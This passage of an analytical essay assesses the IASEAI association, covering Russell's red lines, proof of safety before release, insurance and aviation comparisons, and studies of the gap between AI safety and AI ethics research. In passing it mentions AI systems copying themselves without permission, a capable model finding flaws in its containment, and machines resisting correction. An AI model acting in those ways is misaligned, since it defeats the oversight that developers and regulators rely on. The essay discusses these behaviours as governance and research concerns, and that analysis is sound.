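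But he does not reject liability. In the January session he argued that companies facing lawsuits will want insurance, and that insurers will insist on safety. When early domestic electricity caused fires and electrocutions, insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products.

His other example was the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. By his figures, the affair cost about $80 billion and gave Airbus the lead in commercial aviation for years. This is the closest he comes to answering JD Vance's claim that regulation would lose America its lead, since here weak regulation did the damage. One case cannot show that the same would happen in AI, but it does show that the prospect of enormous losses may not deter a company, which supports checking before release. The case also bears on who should do the checking, because the US aviation regulator left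 much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The regulator did certify the aircraft, although Russell says in the summary that Boeing bypassed certification.

### What would count as proof

The kind of proof a developer could offer depends on the red line. For the rule against a system copying itself without permission, the developer could try to prove that the software around the model gives it no way to send its files elsewhere, and might not need to prove anything about the model itself. Such a proof depends on its assumptions, and a capable model may find a flaw in a part of the system that the proof left out.

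Whether advice on biological weapons breaks the rule, by contrast, depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows, and nobody has an exact definition that a proof could use. For this rule, "proof" could currently mean only a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Benjamin Hilton described at the 2025 conference.

The tolerated risk also varies with the harm. Russell suggested that one impersonation of a human per month might be acceptable. How strict that limit is depends on what it covers. If it covers a whole service that handles a billion conversations a month, the model may fail only once in a billion conversations. By the $3/N$ rule, a developer relying on tests alone would need three billion conversations without a failure.

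Russell's limit for extinction risk, one in 100 million per year, comes to about 80 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Road accidents kill a million or more people a year, so the limit is hard to justify just by counting deaths among people now living. It makes more sense if extinction is also bad because it prevents all future generations, or because nobody agreed to the risk. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might accept a higher limit, but the 20% chance of extinction that also came up in the session, spread evenly over twenty years, is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

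### The developers' objection

When developers say that nobody can yet supply such proof, Russell points to aviation and medicine. He made a similar comparison in 2023, when he asked an audience whether they would board an untested plane and told them that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", Fortune (2023) reported.

Aviation supports his argument better than medicine does. Stellar Moments reports him saying that an aircraft engine must run for 80,000 hours without failure before certification. That would take nine years, whereas the endurance test in US rules lasts 150 hours. A clean 150-hour run alone shows only that failures occur less than about once in 50 hours. Yet the same rules require the maker to show that the most hazardous failures will occur less than about once in ten million hours of flight. Engineers can show this through analysis because they understand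 how engines fail. AI developers do not yet understand their models this well, and a regulator might insist that they do because testing alone cannot show that dangerous failures are rare enough.

Medicines reach the market on much weaker evidence. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out only risks above about one in 1,000. Regulators approve the drug anyway if the benefits are large enough, then watch for rarer problems. The comparison with medicine therefore supports Russell's view of who should have to provide the evidence, but not his demand for near-certainty.

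Developers could also point out that aeroplanes flew for more than twenty years before the United States began to certify them. The best answer is that an early aeroplane could kill only the few people in it or beneath it. That answer is strong for red lines whose violation could kill millions, but weak for impersonation, where a society can survive mistakes and learn from them. A regulator could sensibly demand proof for the potentially catastrophic red lines and use fines for those like impersonation.

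Enforcement is also difficult because anyone can copy software and publish it anonymously. Russell proposes building the check into chips. A developer would attach a proof of safety to its program, and the chip would verify the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and no central authority would have to approve each program. Chips are also easier to control than software because making them takes huge factories and tens of thousands of engineers. But developers would still have to find a way to prove their programs safe, which the scheme doesn't help them do.

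### Since the conference

Russell's allies are also pursuing red lines through a separate campaign. The Berkeley centre he founded co-organised a call for governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Hinton, Bengio, Ressa and Stiglitz, who all spoke at IASEAI '25, signed the call. The number of prominent signatories has since grown from more than 200 to over 300. In its announcement, the campaign calls for enforceable bans on certain uses and behaviours but does not mention proof before release, so a treaty on its terms could still fall short of what the association wants.

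The association mainly plans to gain access to the organizations that write the rules. In January it was seeking formal liaison with the International Organization for Standardization and accreditation at the UN and UNESCO. It was also seeking to establish regional chapters. Russell calls the conference annual, which implies a third in 2027.

Independent verification has moved faster. A US federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, names IVOs, as do laws already in force in some states, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each pointed towards outside evaluation of their most advanced models. The association can claim only a small part of the credit, because the Paris workshop was part of a longer campaign by Fathom, which had held a panel under almost the same name in New Delhi the week before. This approach also differs greatly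 from the association's red lines. In the version that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out, companies opt in to verification, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out and release its model anyway.

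## Whether it brings AI safety and AI ethics together

The two fields in the association's name developed separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic unless researchers first worked out how to align it. Engineers later turned this worry into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its goal. AI ethics grew out of applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers mostly examine systems already in use. If a hiring program rejects too many women, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past decisions the program learned from.

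### The argument about priority

Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticised Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she told Fortune (2023), referring to discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography of women. She was also upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held a powerful position at Google, especially after the company parted in 2020 with her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before companies sold them widely.

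Mitchell could accept that extinction is possible and still make this complaint, because talent, money and political attention are limited. If they go to speculative harms, the people whom AI already hurts have to wait. Researchers can also measure a present harm, try a remedy and see whether it worked, which they can't do with a disaster that has never happened.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell* page, Russell makes a case for prioritizing AI safety. He argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than they are. They would then have to keep control of those machines forever. The possible loss is so large that even a small probability of it matters. Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas a bank can withdraw a biased lending program and compensate the applicants.

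Russell's argument holds only if the probability is more than negligible and research done now would reduce it. Mitchell's holds only if the two causes compete for the same resources, which academic publishing offers a rough way to check. Roytburg and Miller count 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety has clearly not crowded ethics out of these conferences, though it may still have drawn funding or ministers' attention away from ethics.

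Some engineers also complain that calls for "justice" in ethics research don't show them what to change in a model. They are often right, but this is a weak reason to ignore the research. A finding that a program should not make a certain decision at all can be useful even if it doesn't point to a change in the code.

### Shared causes and remedies

Many of the harms that worry each field have the same cause. Companies profit from releasing products early and pay for only part of the damage. Joseph Stiglitz took roughly this view at IASEAI '25. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* reports that Stiglitz called the main problems with AI sociopolitical rather than technical, and described trillion-dollar companies as "testimony to regulatory failure".

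The fields could also share remedies. A law that lets outside experts inspect a model would help people looking for racial bias and people looking for deception. Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics auditors borrow interpretability tools from safety researchers. Ethics researchers, in turn, know how to involve the public in design, which could help decide whose values an AI system should follow.

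However, some remedies conflict. According to Knott, Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation argued during the Paris summit that open-source AI lets citizens be users rather than just consumers. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a serious problem if the model turns out to be dangerous. The association addresses this disagreement in none of its five policy goals for 2026, perhaps because its members would find it hard to settle.

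### How wide the gap is

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from general AI and language-processing conferences and three specialist ones. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between counts as mixed. Each author gets a score the same way, based on all their papers.

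The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links join people on the same side. If people in two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

But the method probably exaggerates the divide. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together under the study's definitions, because the paper would count in both their records and make at least one of them mixed. The study does report links between the two sides, so it presumably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they were closer to. Mixed authors make up 51% of the authors it analysed, all of whom had at least two papers.

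Writing a paper together therefore pulls both authors' scores in the same direction. For someone with only two papers, the joint paper is half the record. Many co-authors would get the same label even if people chose partners without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compare their result with networks in which they shuffle the labels among authors, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

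The study also describes contact between the fields as fragile, because 88.1% of the shortest chains between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with safety or ethics and arises because a few prolific authors connect everyone else in the network.

The most informative figures show how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of co-authors. Each step in the chain, called a hop, joins two people who have written together.

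| Pair of authors | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops | Within 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If authors were labeled safety or ethics at random, 21.5% of safety-ethics pairs would be connected within five hops, so the two fields are somewhat separate. Yet within five hops, ethics authors are more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to work in scattered groups, so an association that wants to unite the fields may first have to help them connect with one another.

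In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) question whether safety research is mostly about extinction. They found 2,666 papers by searching two academic databases for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and added 117 papers linked to eleven influential ones. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with problems caused by noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing on corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about extinction.

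"AI Safety for Everyone", a literature review, concludes that AI safety continues older work on making aircraft and medicines safe, and that the field should welcome people who doubt the extinction arguments. Its search may make the field look more like ordinary engineering than it is, because engineers use "robust" for almost any method that copes with messy data, and the review excludes the online forums where people discuss loss of control most. It also covers nothing after 1 November 2023. Still, it identifies many engineers whom the association could recruit without asking them to take a view on extinction.

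The review also shows how far the field is from the association's mission of guaranteed safety. Only about 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, and researchers often hadn't tested these algorithms in practice. The algorithms they did test often lacked such proofs.

### Who takes part

The association's leaders come mainly from AI safety. Russell and Mark Nitzberg run it, and Max Tegmark sat on the steering committee. On the Council's Community Committee, by contrast, five of the six members CDAC Network names work mainly on AI's ethical and social effects: Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni, Francesca Rossi, Gaia Marcus and Helen McElhinney. The sixth, Tara Steele, aims to bridge ethics, governance and long-term safety, according to Children and Screens' *Tara Steele*. The committee has other members, and a policy or research committee may have a different mix. But on the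 available evidence, ethics researchers have a real role in the association, although safety researchers hold the top posts.

The speakers at IASEAI '25 were more evenly balanced. Of seventeen better-documented speakers, seven work mainly on loss of control or other catastrophes: Russell, Hinton, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan, Benjamin Hilton and Toby Ord. Five concentrate on present social harms: Mitchell, Stiglitz, Kate Crawford, Maria Ressa and Philip Chetwynd of Agence France-Presse. The other five, including Gillian Hadfield and Evi Micha, do not clearly belong to either group. This rough count covers less than half the programme, and famous people get more coverage in published accounts.

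The clearest sign of change since 2023 is that Mitchell spoke at the same conference as Hinton and then joined the Council. Her opposition to fully autonomous agents was also close to Bengio and Tegmark's preference for "tool AI", so people can evidently agree that some systems should not be built even when they disagree about which harm matters most.

### Common problems or a shared programme

The AI safety and AI ethics groups often seem to have met in the same place but discussed different problems. Stiglitz blamed companies' incentives, while Tegmark said the danger was competent AI that nobody knows how to control. Ressa did confront the technical researchers. Knott noted that she pointed at the audience and held "AI people" responsible for the state of online information. At IASEAI '26, most of the human values panellists named by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab came from AI policy and human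 rights, including Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study for the association's community, praise the association as a first step towards unifying the fields. But they observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the work. Compulsory co-authorship might encourage people to just add a name from the other field. Mixed reviewing seems more promising, since authors would have to persuade someone who does not share their assumptions.

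There was some joint work in 2026. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes a workshop on human oversight organised by Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, a German research centre, with Markus Langer of Freiburg and Johann Laux of Oxford. They asked how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement, and what makes it effective. For example, someone who approves every recommendation a machine makes is involved in the decisions but is hardly overseeing them. Both AI safety and AI ethics need answers to these questions, whether the machine is ranking loan applications or running a laboratory.

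DFKI researchers also presented GRACE, a design for controlling AI agents that combines the two fields' concerns. Its moral module holds logical rules about which actions are permissible in which circumstances. It learns these rules from a "moral instructor", usually a person. A decision module then looks for the most effective action the rules allow, and a guardian checks that the agent complies. The researchers illustrate the design with an AI therapy assistant, which might have a rule about when it may break a patient's confidence to prevent violence.

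Keeping the moral rules separate lets inspectors read and test them, which is much harder when a model absorbs them in training. A developer might also be able to prove something about a component like the guardian. But a system that misjudges a situation will apply the wrong rule, and someone still has to choose the instructor. A patient, a hospital and a government could each want a different one. GRACE therefore gives ethics researchers a definite place in the system for their answers, but they still have to agree on them.

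### Compared with other meetings

Other meetings bring together some of the same people:

| Meeting | Who attends | How organisers choose | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | scholars from several disciplines | peer review | published papers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | senior scientists from China and elsewhere | invitation | joint statements |
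| AI summit series | national leaders, company heads, some researchers | governments invite | negotiated declarations |
| IASEAI conferences | researchers, campaigners, officials, some company staff | applications with an abstract or statement of interest (2025) | talks, workshops and, in 2025, a call to action |

AIES was interdisciplinary long before the association existed. Its chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy, according to the proceedings of its ninth meeting (AAAI, 2026). Its published papers are a better scholarly record than a call to action because anyone can check them. But its main purpose is to advance research, and it does not draft demands for governments.

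IDAIS has the opposite strengths. Its meetings are small enough for participants to agree on a text, and they include leading Chinese scientists, whom any global agreement would need. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice before one in Shanghai in July 2025, which Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao attended. Participants at the Beijing meeting recommended red lines for AI in 2024, two years before the association included them in its goals. But IDAIS concentrates on extreme risks, so it does little to connect safety with ethics.

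The summits have power that the others lack, but they are poor places to work out technical rules. Knott describes the Paris summit as a leaders' meeting alongside "a rather cheesy media event". At a workshop of national AI safety institutes that week, speakers called the summit a wasted opportunity. They had wanted AI companies to present their safety procedures there for outside experts to criticise.

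At IASEAI, a researcher can present a paper on voting rules, hear a journalist describe a disinformation campaign and then help draft a policy with a civil servant. None of these other meetings offers that combination. The association also has a Council and working groups that can continue the discussion between conferences. This matters more than who attends, because two days in Paris are too short for people from different fields to solve a problem together.

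The two fields can also cooperate outside the association. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, has backing from the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Campaigners can sign a common text while still disagreeing about priorities, but researchers need to agree on much more to build or test something together.

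### Talking to the already convinced

The Center for AI Policy objected that IASEAI '25 mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. It argued that the debate also has to include people who distrust regulation because they worry about economic competitiveness, national security or government power. This point became more pressing a few days later, when the US and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration.

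The description of the audience is too narrow. Only one of Knott's five pages of notes on the conference, the page on Tegmark, is mainly about losing control of AI. The others cover economic power, online information, energy use and methods for consulting the public. So an attendee from a safety group and one with broader interests could come away with different pictures of the event. The participants also disagreed about substance. Zico Kolter resisted others' comparisons of AI with destructive technologies, and Dragan works for one of the companies the association wants to regulate.

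Organizers also have good reason to bring together people who share an aim. A medical society does not have to invite opponents of medicine to every meeting, and researchers cannot design a workable safety test if they spend each session arguing about whether to have one.

But this defence works better for a research conference than for an association that wants binding laws. Opponents of such laws were easy to find in Paris that week. Knott reports that Yann LeCun of Meta called AI regulation "medieval" at the AI, Science and Society conference, another event held around the summit. A debate between LeCun and Russell would have tested the association's case more than another warning from Hinton. The 2026 conference did a little better by including Dean Ball, the former White House official, but it needed more participants like him.

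### Signs of influence

The OECD and UNESCO have given the association a place to meet and access to officials. However, there is no clear public evidence that a government or company has changed a rule or a product because of the association's work, which is not surprising for an organisation founded in 2024. Knott points out that the Paris summit's declaration did not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

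Even if governments adopted one of the association's goals, it would be hard to know whom to credit. IDAIS asked for red lines earlier, and many other groups want to protect children from chatbots. A law that used the association's wording would be more convincing evidence of its influence, as would an official's statement that its work had changed a decision.

The association may have come closest to practical influence so far among its Affiliates. One of them, CDAC Network, is preparing SAFE AI, a framework for humanitarian work, and says the right to know when AI shapes decisions about people is fundamental to it. McElhinney chairs the association's working group on that subject, but she is also a founding architect of SAFE AI, so the idea may have come to the association from CDAC Network.
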